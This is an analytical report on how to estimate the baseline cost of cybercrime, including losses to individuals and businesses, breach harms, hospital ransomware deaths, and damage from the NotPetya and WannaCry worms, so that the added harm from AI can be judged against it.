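To estimate losses to individuals, Lukošiūtė and colleagues used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults by Breen, Herley and Redmiles. It asked about six crimes: bank or card fraud, undelivered goods, unpaid sales, extortion, overpayment scams, and scams that demand a fee in advance. Multiplying the share of adults who were victims of each crime by their average loss, then adding the results, gives about $49 per adult per year.

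Bank and card fraud makes up $38 of the $49. About 1.08% of those surveyed had lost money this way, and they lost $3,546 on average. In a sample of 10,000, that is roughly 108 people, so more than three-quarters of the worldwide estimate depends on the losses these Americans remembered.

To scale this up, Lukošiūtė and colleagues multiplied the $49 by 1.25 for inflation, by 267 million American adults, and by 3.8 for the ratio of world to American GDP. This gives $62 billion. To include other crimes against individuals, they then divided by the six crimes' share of all such crime. They list this share as 14% in their inputs but use 30% in their printed formula. Dividing by 30% gives $207 billion and dividing by 14% gives $444 billion, but their printed answer is $240 billion. They settled on about $200 billion, close to the result for 30%. With 14%, their total for all cybercrime would be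 nearly $750 billion instead of $500 billion.

The 30% is the six crimes' share of incidents, but the calculation needs their share of the money lost. In the FBI figures for 2025, investment fraud, which the survey did not ask about, accounts for 7% of complaints but 41% of losses. Lukošiūtė and colleagues mention this problem but keep the original method. Using the FBI's dollar figures wouldn't solve it. The six crimes make up only about 5% of the losses reported to the FBI, and dividing by 5% would put losses to individuals at well over $1 trillion. That is probably far too high, because people usually report card fraud to their bank, not the FBI.

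*Tracking the unseen*, by Doyle and Moschetta, cites research by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance suggesting that scammers stole more than $442 billion in 2024–25, more than double the $200 billion that Lukošiūtė and colleagues adopted for losses to individuals. Lukošiūtė and colleagues also tried to estimate the income of scam centres, many of them in South-East Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to defraud strangers. If 370,000 workers each brought in $25,000 a month, the lowest quota they found, the gangs would take $111 billion a year. But workers may often miss their quotas. An estimate based on the ransoms that gangs demand for releasing workers, assuming that each worker stays for about a year, gives at most $35 billion. Lukošiūtė and colleagues think the true figure lies between the two. Since scam centres are only one part of the fraud business, $200 billion for all losses to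 individuals is plausible, but so is a considerably larger figure.

Lukošiūtė and colleagues based their estimate for defence on figures from three market research firms, which put worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. They took $200 billion as a rough midpoint. Some of this pays for repairs after attacks, which the business estimate already includes, so they counted only the share spent on prevention. They had no data on that share and assumed it was half, or $100 billion. If it were a quarter or three-quarters, the overall total would be $50 billion lower or higher. The $100 billion may also be too low because it is based on security companies' sales, which leave out the wages of their customers' own security staff.

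### The total and its range

Adding $200 billion for businesses, $200 billion for individuals and $100 billion for defence gives the $500 billion total. Lukošiūtė and colleagues think there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The outline near the start of their report gives a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion, with no stated level of confidence. The wider range is better to use, because it would be reasonable to change the factor of 3 to 5, or the 30% to 14%, and either change alone would take the total above $550 billion.

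GovAI's technical reports receive feedback from outside experts but no formal peer review. However, Lukošiūtė and colleagues published their inputs and said which were guesses, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check it for mistakes.

### Scaling up the FBI's complaints

The FBI received just over a million cybercrime complaints in 2025, reporting losses of $20.877 billion. Some people use this total as the worldwide cost of cybercrime, but it includes only losses reported to the bureau. The FBI attributed $8.6 billion to investment fraud, $3 billion to business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments, and $2.1 billion to fake technical support.

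The FBI counted $32 million in ransomware losses from about 3,600 complaints, or roughly $9,000 each. It says this figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and equipment, and the cost of outside help with recovery. The figure also omits losses from victims who give no amount or who report to a local FBI office. The $32 million is therefore not a sound estimate of what ransomware costs the United States.

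Lukošiūtė and colleagues estimate worldwide losses from the FBI's total for the United States. They multiply that total by 10, assuming that victims report 10% of crimes, and by 3.8, assuming that losses are proportional to GDP. This gives $631 billion for 2024. The same method gives $793 billion for 2025 (20.877 × 10 × 3.8). If victims reported 90% of crimes, which Lukošiūtė and colleagues consider an extreme assumption, the 2025 figure would be $88 billion (20.877 ÷ 0.9 × 3.8).

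This scaling counts foreign losses twice. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that nearly $1.6 billion of the losses came from complaints outside the United States. Removing them before multiplying reduces the estimate from $793 billion to about $733 billion.

A more serious problem is the assumption that unreported crimes cost as much on average as reported ones. Losses in the FBI's complaints about undelivered goods and unpaid sales average about $8,900, but the survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles found average losses of $117 for undelivered goods and $419 for unpaid sales. The FBI's average for card and cheque fraud is about $15,000, while the survey's average for bank and card fraud is $3,546. The two sources define the crimes somewhat differently and are five years apart, but inflation can't explain gaps this large. People are evidently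 much more likely to complain to the FBI after losing a lot of money. If victims report one crime in ten, and the unreported crimes cost a tenth as much on average, the world total for 2025 falls from $793 billion to about $151 billion.

These totals also cover mainly direct costs, so they can't be used to confirm the $500 billion figure, which includes response and defence costs. They are more comparable to two of Lukošiūtė and colleagues' estimates, $200 billion in losses to individuals and roughly $75 billion in direct losses to businesses. The sum of about $275 billion falls between $88 billion and $793 billion, but that range is so wide that it offers only weak support.

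We also can't tell from the complaints how fast cybercrime is growing. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an average of about 38% a year, but some of this could come from more victims reporting. Among British businesses, the share with a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys and then stayed there. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1% in the 2026 survey. The two sources cover different countries and largely different crimes, but an analyst projecting losses without AI could justify very different growth rates by choosing one or the other.

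### Why some totals reach trillions

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published three models of the cost of cyber risk in 2018. Lukošiūtė and colleagues report that the models' results range from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion.

| RAND model | Direct costs | Total costs | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $275 billion | $799 billion | An analysis of about 50 Dutch companies |
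| 2 | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion | Accounts of 4,447 listed companies |
| 3 | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion | About 900 recorded attacks, 2005–2015 |

The first two models estimate how much value attackers could destroy or steal in each industry, then add the effects on other industries. Neither model includes the probability of an attack, so they measure exposure, meaning what could be lost, rather than what attackers take or destroy in a year. For example, a town with 1,000 houses worth $300,000 each has $300 million exposed to fire. If two houses burn down in a typical year, the yearly loss is $600,000, or 1/500 of the amount exposed.

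Model 1 uses the Dutch data to estimate what fraction of a company's assets is vulnerable. Model 2 treats all assets as vulnerable, including those no hacker could damage, such as a cornfield. This is why its total is more than ten times larger.

Model 3 starts from real attacks, but only severe ones recorded in a commercial database. It calculates what share of revenue each victim lost and applies those shares to the output of entire industries, as if every company had suffered a similar attack. The resulting $22.5 trillion is about 22% of world GDP. Lukošiūtė and colleagues have very low confidence in the three models as measures of actual losses, and point out that RAND did not build them for that purpose. The models could still be useful for exploring how bad losses could get.

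The most widely repeated figure in the trillions comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, a research company that publishes Cybercrime Magazine. Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, reports the company's prediction that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025. The article lists the costs covered, such as stolen money, lost productivity and reputational harm, but doesn't include the amount for each or the method used to calculate it. Lukošiūtė and colleagues list a similar figure, $9.5 trillion for 2024 from the security company eSentire, among the estimates with no published method.

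The $10.5 trillion comes to about $1,300 for every person on earth. GDP measures what a country produces, and stolen savings and damaged reputations are not production, so the total doesn't support Braue's description of cybercrime as the world's third-largest economy. Nobody receives the money a company loses when its factory stands idle, so that part of the total doesn't belong in what he calls the greatest transfer of wealth in history. Braue quotes the article's sponsor, who owns a security consultancy, as saying that calling cybercrime a trillion-dollar problem "wakes people up".

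Braue also quotes IBM's average cost of a data breach, $4.88 million, from a study of 604 organisations. That may be a fair average for those organisations, but it is about 460 times the £8,260 in the British survey. Using IBM's figure instead in the business calculation above would give a world total of $81 trillion, which is most of the world's yearly output.

An inflated total can make the harm an AI system adds look either negligible or catastrophic, depending on how the total is used. If the system adds $10 billion a year in losses, that is only 0.1% of a $10.5 trillion total. But if the estimate is that the system makes criminals 1% more effective, applying that percentage to the same total would give $105 billion a year in added losses.

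### Earlier academic estimates

Academic estimates are generally lower. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) and its update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), Ross Anderson and colleagues separated older crimes that had moved online from new ones that depend on computers. In 2019 they estimated that tax and welfare fraud cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year, payment fraud tens of dollars, and the new computer crimes tens of cents. Defending against payment fraud and the new crimes added tens of dollars. The pattern had changed little since 2012.

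The American survey that Lukošiūtė and colleagues used fits this fairly well, with $38 per adult for bank and card fraud and 88 cents for extortion, including ransomware. However, the survey dates from 2020, before the growth in cryptocurrency investment scams, and did not cover losses to businesses. Lukošiūtė and colleagues also leave out tax and welfare fraud, which was the largest item for Anderson and colleagues. Comparing the two totals would therefore show little about whether cybercrime had become more costly.

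### How large a rise would matter

The table shows how much AI would have to increase cybercrime for the added damage to reach the thresholds in companies' policies or in law. It uses the $500 billion baseline of Lukošiūtė and colleagues and both ends of their 90% interval.

| Added damage per year | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
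| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

At the low estimate of $100 billion a year, AI would have to double the cost of cybercrime to add another $100 billion. At the high estimate of $1 trillion, a 10% increase would be enough, and that could happen without AI giving criminals any new abilities. Both percentages would be lower if the total included the harms that Lukošiūtė and colleagues leave out.

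The 20% in the middle column also depends on every part of the $500 billion rising by the same proportion. But $100 billion of it is spending on defence, which doesn't go up automatically when criminals become more productive. If defence spending stayed the same, losses would have to rise by 25% to add $100 billion. If AI helped only with attacks on businesses and public bodies, and not with fraud against individuals, losses from those attacks would have to rise by 50% to add the same amount. Applying a percentage from a hacking test to the full $500 billion will therefore overstate the damage.

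Lukošiūtė and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to detect gradual increases in the total cost caused by AI. Even a 20% rise would be hard to identify, since the estimate based on FBI complaints rose 26% in a single year and nobody knows how much of that came from better reporting.

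## Counting stolen data, espionage and disrupted services

The $500 billion estimate would leave out much of the harm even if every number in it were exact. Lukošiūtė and colleagues exclude indirect costs such as deaths, lost access to public services and stolen ideas, as well as costs to national security.

These exclusions leave out much of the harm from spying. Lukošiūtė and colleagues say their estimate includes damage from state-sponsored espionage, because they define cybercrime by what the attacker does and not by the motive. But spies mostly take secrets, not money, and losing a secret causes either indirect costs or harm to national security, which the estimate excludes. It still counts the cost of investigating the break-in and replacing equipment. If a foreign state used AI to steal twice as many secrets, the estimated total might hardly change.

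### Four attacks

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had copied its records on about 22 million people. Most of these were files from background checks, which cover relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. American officials suspected China. According to The Washington Post, the CIA then withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing. China could have compared the embassy's staff with the State Department employees in the stolen files and suspected anyone missing from the files of being a spy. The government agreed in 2022 to pay $63 million to settle the victims' claims, but the ability to post intelligence officers abroad under cover has no market price. The public also doesn't know whether anyone has used the files to recruit or expose an agent.

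In 2017 hackers stole the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau. In 2019 Equifax agreed to a settlement of at least $575 million, including up to $425 million for the people affected. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of China's military with the theft. If China wanted the data for intelligence, few of the victims may ever suffer fraud because of it, and the settlement could exceed their financial losses. But the settlement could be far too small if the data later reaches criminals.

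Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom American officials link to the Chinese state. The White House said in December 2024 that the group had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The FBI later said the campaign had affected at least 200 American organisations and dated back to at least 2019. The hackers reportedly took call records for more than a million people, though officials thought they had intercepted the calls and messages of fewer than 100. They also reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps, which could reveal whom the American authorities are watching. No government has published a total cost. For an intrusion like this, how long the hackers had access and what they could have done with it are more informative than the number of people affected.

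The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 did most of its damage by stopping a service. The company, owned by UnitedHealth, is the largest processor of medical claims in the United States, according to HealthExec's *Feds make it official*. When ransomware shut down its systems, doctors and hospitals could not get paid, and Medicare, the government's health insurance programme, had to make emergency payments. The US health department, HHS (2024), called the attack a direct threat to "critically needed patient care". The company paid a $22 million ransom, but one of the criminals kept the data anyway, according to HIPAA Journal. Cybersecurity Dive reported $1.7 billion in direct response costs by the end of September 2024. Most systems were working again by late April 2024, but the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024, updated June 2026)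 reports that medical practices were still dealing with financial and legal effects. Nobody has established how many patients missed treatment or died because of the attack.

| Attack | People whose data was taken | Known cost used here | Cost per person | Main harm left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | 22.1 million | $63 million settlement | $2.85 | Exposure of intelligence officers and their contacts |
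| Equifax | 147 million | Up to $425 million for victims | $2.89 | Later fraud, and use of the data by a foreign state |
| Salt Typhoon | More than 1 million | No published total | Unknown | Years of access to telephone networks |
| Change Healthcare | 192.7 million | $1.7 billion in early response costs | $8.82 | Missed and delayed care |

The OPM and Equifax settlements come to almost the same amount per person, although the OPM files on people's debts, relatives and mental health were far more revealing than the Social Security numbers stolen from Equifax. A settlement depends on what victims can prove in court and what the law lets them claim, so it is a poor measure of what they lost.

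### Counting records

The number of people whose data was stolen is the easiest figure to find, because American law requires healthcare organisations to report large breaches. But even this figure can be unreliable. Change Healthcare first reported 500 people as a placeholder, then raised the number to 100 million, 190 million and finally 192.7 million. According to TechTarget, the company could not remove every duplicate, partly because names were spelled differently.

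Adding up several breaches makes the count of people affected less reliable. Large healthcare breaches reported in 2023 affected more than 134 million people, according to HHS. Adding the Change Healthcare attack brings the total to about 327 million, nearly the population of the United States. That total must include many people twice and leave others out.

Counting stolen records can also exaggerate the growth in attacks. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers rose from 43 in 2016 to 91 in 2021, while the number of people whose data they exposed rose from about 1.3 million to more than 16.5 million. The number of people exposed rose about thirteenfold while attacks roughly doubled, because the average attack exposed about 181,000 people in 2021, up from about 30,000 in 2016.

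Counting records also gives an email address the same weight as a therapist's notes. The theft of notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, affected about 33,000 patients, a tiny fraction of the number at Change Healthcare. But the attacker blackmailed patients with what they had told their therapists, and this contributed to one patient's suicide, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Sorting stolen records by what someone could do with them, and for how long, would be more useful. A thief can keep misusing a fingerprint or a diagnosis because nobody can replace it, whereas a bank can replace a card number within days.

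### Putting a price on stolen secrets

Economists sometimes estimate the cost of a breach from the victim's share price. They use the wider stock market to predict how the shares would have performed without the news, and treat any shortfall as the cost. Equifax's shares lost about a third of their value, or roughly $6 billion, in little more than a week after it announced its breach, but had recovered nearly all of it by the middle of 2019. An analyst could therefore report a loss of $6 billion or almost nothing, depending on the period chosen. Neither figure would measure the harm to the 147 million people whose data was stolen, most of whom owned no Equifax shares.

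The method works even less well for stolen designs and research. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares normally move by 2% a day. If a rival's theft of a design will eventually cost the company $50 million, its shares should fall by 0.5%, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. Investors also can't react to a theft that nobody has announced. As Lukošiūtė and colleagues point out, even a company that discovers a theft may not know for a long time what the thieves took or how they will use it.

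Court cases over trade secrets provide more detail, but they can produce very different figures for the same theft. Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine company, obtained software from its American supplier AMSC by recruiting an AMSC employee. After Sinovel's conviction in 2018, the judge put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, while the US Justice Department said that its shareholders had lost more than $1 billion. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. Such cases are also unrepresentative. A theft reaches court only if someone identifies the thief, a court has jurisdiction and the secret seems worth the legal fees, so a government that steals research for its own laboratories will rarely end up there.

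### Deaths during hospital attacks

Hospitals record deaths, so researchers can measure some of the harm from ransomware without putting a price on it. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to insurance claims from Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. An earlier version of the study, by McGlave and colleagues, identified 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals.

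Attacked hospitals send ambulances elsewhere, which may change their mix of patients, so comparing all deaths before and during an attack would be misleading. The researchers focused on patients already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, and compared them with patients admitted in the previous five weeks who had left or died before it began. Because sicker people stay longer, the patients still in hospital tend to be sicker. The researchers allowed for this by making the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack.

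At those control hospitals, the death rate was 2.77 percentage points higher among patients still in hospital on the date of the attack than among the earlier patients. At attacked hospitals, it was 3.95 points higher. The difference, 1.18 points, is the estimated effect of the attack before adjusting for the patients' characteristics and treatment. In the published version, Neprash and colleagues estimated the effect at 1.27 points after these adjustments. They also used a second control group, hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later.

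| Version | Control hospitals | Added deaths per 100 patients | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Same state, different hospital region | 0.77 | 20.7% |
| Earlier | Attacked later | 1.2 | 36.0% |
| Published | Matched hospitals in the same state, different region | 1.27 | 34% |
| Published | Attacked later | 1.40 | 38% |

All four estimates point to more deaths, though the first is only marginally significant (P = 0.07). The estimate using hospitals in the same state rose by about two-thirds between the versions, so the choice of comparison matters a good deal. When Neprash and colleagues left out two large attacks that had each hit several hospitals, the estimates fell only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but became less certain.

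The earlier version found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, which is harder to explain. The attacks may mostly have hastened deaths that would have happened within weeks anyway. Or an increase of about one percentage point may be harder to detect over the longer period because more people die for unrelated reasons.

According to Straw and colleagues, the published study estimates that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. Paubox, an email security company, reports that an earlier version estimated 42 to 67. The two ends of the published range come from the two control groups, and the range doesn't include statistical error. Both ends imply about 5,400 exposed patients (69 ÷ 0.0127 and 76 ÷ 0.0140). Applying the study's margins of error to that number gives a range of roughly 20 to 125 deaths.

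The number for all patients is probably higher, because the study leaves out younger people with private insurance and anyone whose Medicare cover came through a private plan. The main estimate also excludes patients who arrived during an attack. McGlave and colleagues found that deaths among these patients rose by 12.6% to 14.5%, but this evidence is weaker because the hospitals may have been admitting different kinds of patients.

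An attack on one hospital can also harm patients at neighbouring hospitals, which must take the ambulances it turns away. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. But Straw and colleagues cite research on people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital. At hospitals near an attacked one, the share of these patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. One survivor among 22 patients would produce the 4.5% figure, so the true size of the fall is uncertain. The two findings are compatible because an overcrowded emergency department affects patients who are already admitted less than those who need treatment within minutes.

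American regulators commonly value preventing a death at $10 million or more, which would make these 69 to 76 deaths worth about $700 million. That is nearly three times the hospitals' lost revenue, which comes to about $245 million if each of the 163 attacks cost $1.5 million, the average McGlave and colleagues estimate. But spread over six years, the value of the deaths would be only about 0.02% of a $500 billion yearly total. Deaths need a separate count because even a large increase would barely change a total of that size.

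### Other ways to measure disruption

Cyberattacks that disrupt hospitals can also harm patients without killing them. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and found 132 distinct harms to patients, then added 184 from posts on Reddit. These included interrupted radiotherapy, cancelled operations and cancer drugs that doctors had to prescribe from memory. In one study of patients with hip fractures, the share who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% to 3.1% after an attack. The review shows what can go wrong but not how often, because a harm that affected one patient counts the same as one that affected thousands. The researchers also could not independently verify the Reddit posts.

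Another approach is to count the services that stop working. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, after a faulty software update disabled computers around the world in July 2024. The same method could be used for a deliberate attack. They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. Of the nearly 1,100 online services they examined, 239 directly supported patient care. Adding up the hours each of these services was unavailable would give a measure of disruption that doesn't depend on a hospital's revenue.

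Some attacks matter to governments despite having almost no financial cost, so counting only repair bills would make them seem trivial. Doyle and Moschetta describe an attack on a Norwegian dam that released large volumes of water for several hours. Norway blamed a hostile state or its sympathisers and interpreted the attack as a demonstration of what the attackers could do.

Recovery can harm patients too. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* reports a study that found more deaths among heart attack patients in the months and years after a hospital data breach. The study attributed the extra deaths to hospitals' later security changes, not to the hackers. An accountant would record those changes as spending on defence. Less is known about the long-term effects of ransomware. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware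 attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that University of Minnesota researchers have received $2.4 million for the first study of those effects on rural hospitals and others that serve poorer patients.

### Counting the same loss twice

Because much of the harm from data breaches reaches the public as fraud, an analyst can easily count the same money more than once.

Suppose thieves steal card details from a shop, which spends $5 million on investigators and new systems. Fraudsters use the cards to take $8 million from customers. The banks refund the customers, and the shop then compensates the banks. The total loss is $13 million, made up of $8 million in fraud and $5 million in clean-up costs. But the customers may report losing $8 million, the banks $8 million in refunds, and the shop $13 million in costs. An analyst who added the three reports would get $29 million, because the same $8 million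 would be counted three times.

The $500 billion total could contain some of this overlap, because its estimate for individuals may include money that victims later got back, and its estimate for businesses includes compensation paid after a breach. The simplest solution is to count the fraud once, as a loss to whoever ends up bearing it, and count only the other costs of the breach separately.

Deciding which breach caused a fraud is harder. The same woman's Social Security number might have been stolen from both Equifax and Change Healthcare. If a criminal uses it to take out a loan in her name, each company could argue, as the mines could in the asbestos example, that the fraud would have happened without its breach. Accepting both arguments would leave the loss out of the total, while attributing all of it to each company would count it twice.

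Estimates of AI's effect need the same care. Suppose AI helps criminals steal more data and also makes them better at fraud. An analyst who includes likely fraud in the value of the extra stolen records, and then adds the extra fraud separately, would count some of the fraud twice.

### Old data and new tools

Criminals may not use stolen data until years after they take it. Vastaamo's attacker began blackmailing patients in 2020, after break-ins in 2018 and 2019. In 2022, thieves copied encrypted password vaults from LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, but they still had to work out the passwords that protected the vaults. American investigators later linked the vaults to a theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency in January 2024.

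AI could make more of this old data worth exploiting. If criminals held 100 million stolen files, and 1% of them contained something a blackmailer could use to extract $500, the average file would be worth $5. Paying a person $10 to read each file would lose money. If an AI system could do it for 5 cents a file, reading all of them would cost $5 million and could bring in $500 million.

In this example, the old thefts caused no blackmail losses before AI became available. The usual method multiplies existing damage by a percentage uplift, which here would give zero and miss the entire $500 million. The harm AI adds still depends on the earlier thefts, so if criminals had stolen half as many files before AI arrived, AI would have added half as much harm.

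Some evidence suggests that AI makes this kind of search cheaper. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal details such as location, income and sex from Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and using it cost roughly a hundredth as much as using human readers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to analyse data from password-stealing software and build profiles of the victims. The first is a laboratory result using public comments and the second is a single case, so neither shows how much money criminals have made from old data with AI's help.

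Much of the data also loses value with age, as people change their passwords and banks replace their cards. According to Lagasse's *190 million people affected by Change Healthcare cyberattack*, the company said in early 2025 that it knew of no misuse of the stolen data. That is mildly reassuring about the first year, but a medical history can still be sensitive decades later, when it may cost very little to search 192.7 million of them.

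## Estimating rare, very large attacks

The most expensive cyberattacks on record are probably two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and these two also encrypted or wiped data on the machines they reached. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) counts them as the only data-damaging worms since 2009 to have cost at least $1 billion. It estimates that such attacks caused an average of roughly $1 billion in damage a year between 2009 and 2025. All of that damage came from the attacks in May and June 2017, so the average is far below the damage in 2017 and above the damage in every other year.

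Losses from single incidents are just as uneven. According to *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of recorded losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. The mean loss is about 160 times the median and exceeds at least 90% of the losses. A few very large events account for much of the total, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

A baseline for rare attacks needs to give the yearly chance of a loss above certain amounts, such as $1 billion or $100 billion. Analysts can count past attacks that cost more than $1 billion, although the cost of each is uncertain. No attack is known to have cost $100 billion, so for that amount analysts have to rely on near misses, hypothetical scenarios, or a curve fitted to smaller losses.

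### What NotPetya cost

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within about two months, North Korea had used them in WannaCry and Russia had used them in NotPetya. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but the malware also spread to companies such as FedEx, the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It displayed a ransom demand, although paying could not restore the files.

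Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate of NotPetya's damage with a stated method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). Those researchers added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine that NotPetya had hit directly, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight with similar companies that had no such connection. The suppliers showed no clear effect, but the customers' earnings fell by 1.3% of their assets, or about $7.3 billion in total. The two figures total $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

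This estimate could be too high, because some of the lost business went to competitors or was only delayed. The skincare company Beiersdorf, for example, reported that €35 million of sales moved into the next quarter. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Adding Ukraine, and allowing for its lower incomes, would raise the total to about $17 billion.

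Halstead and Righetti also estimated the worldwide cost from Ukraine's losses. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5% of GDP, about $560 million, or $1,100 for each of roughly 500,000 infections. Scaling the cost per infection by income in the other affected countries gives a world total of $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time. The result also looks too low, because the eight companies alone reported $1.8 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion, which matches a figure from former White House adviser Tom Bossert, who published no calculations.

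Losses at the victims' customers make up about four-fifths of the $9.1 billion. Lukošiūtė and colleagues leave such indirect costs out of their $500 billion yearly total, so it isn't directly comparable with NotPetya's $10 billion.

### WannaCry and the older worms

The estimate for WannaCry is weaker. Halstead and Righetti assume that each of its roughly 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000. This gives $4 billion, which they treat as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine.

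Halstead and Righetti also scale up losses at England's National Health Service, one of WannaCry's best-known victims. One study put the cost to hospitals at £5.9 million, while the British health department put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. If the world economy had lost the same share of its output as the NHS lost of its budget, the worldwide damage would be between $4.4 billion and $68 billion. But WannaCry hit the NHS unusually hard. After several adjustments that they describe as highly subjective, Halstead and Righetti arrive at about $1 billion, and they consider anything from $1 billion to $4 billion credible.

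Other totals for WannaCry are higher. Lukošiūtė and colleagues, in a study co-written by Halstead and Righetti, cite up to $10 billion. Others cite $4 billion or $8 billion and attribute both figures to the insurance analytics company Cyence, but Halstead and Righetti could not find the calculations behind either.

Published damage figures for worms before 2005 are almost useless. A dataset compiled by Johansmeyer lists $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, which would make each several times worse than NotPetya. Johansmeyer chose the higher figure whenever sources disagreed, to show that cyber risk was smaller than people claimed even when using high estimates. Estimates of SoBig's damage at one congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

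Many of the largest figures come from mi2g, a security company that kept its model secret. Its data imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise in cybercrime losses. Applying the survey's growth rate to the 1999 figure would reduce the 2003 total from $120 billion to $4 billion. An analyst who included the old figures would conclude that attacks costing over $50 billion had already happened at least twice.

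### Jaguar Land Rover and CrowdStrike

An attack can cost more than $1 billion without spreading around the world. At the end of August 2025 hackers broke into Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, which shut down its systems and stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies major cyber events, put the cost to the United Kingdom at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It estimated that the attack had affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers. More than half of the loss fell on the carmaker, mainly through lost production. As with NotPetya, some of that loss may have been a gain for other companies, since customers could buy a different car.

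The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident, but it shows how quickly a fault in widely used software can do damage. CrowdStrike, a security company, withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

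CrowdStrike's update disabled roughly 13 times as many machines as NotPetya infected. If worldwide losses were three times the Parametrix figure, the cost per machine would be about $1,900, far below the $17,000 for NotPetya. The update left data intact, and many companies restored their machines within days. An attacker who destroyed the data on 8.5 million machines would presumably do much more damage, but the outage suggests that multiplying the cost per machine from one event by the number of machines in another can be misleading.

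### How much worse the worms could have been

WannaCry contained a kill switch. Before encrypting a machine's files, it checked whether a meaningless web address led to a live page, and it stopped if it did. About seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, which halted most of the damage. NotPetya was designed to use its most powerful means of spreading only within networks. Patches for the flaw that both worms exploited had also been available for one to two months, so many possible victims were already safe.

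Halstead and Righetti argue that without these limits either worm could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. They reach this figure by comparing four rough estimates.

| Starting point | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes that infections keep doubling and each costs the same |
| NotPetya costs the world the same share of GDP as Ukraine | $408 billion | Depends on the finance minister's unverified claim |
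| NotPetya destroys the same share of computers worldwide as in Ukraine | $25 billion | Counts only replacement computers |
| Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | Doesn't fully explain the lost business |

The very wide range for WannaCry comes from exponential growth. Infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours, so at that rate 230,000 infections would have become 737,000 after two more hours, 24 million after eight and 444 million after 13. The last figure is more than the roughly 400 million machines that ran a vulnerable version of Windows. The spread would have slowed well before then, as the worm ran out of new machines and companies disconnected their networks. Halstead and Righetti also point out that a company with a tenth of its machines infected may already have to close, so infecting the rest adds much less damage.

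The replacement estimate contains an arithmetic mistake. A Ukrainian official said about 5% of the country's computers were beyond repair. That share of the world's 2 billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at $500 each would cost $50 billion, not $25 billion.

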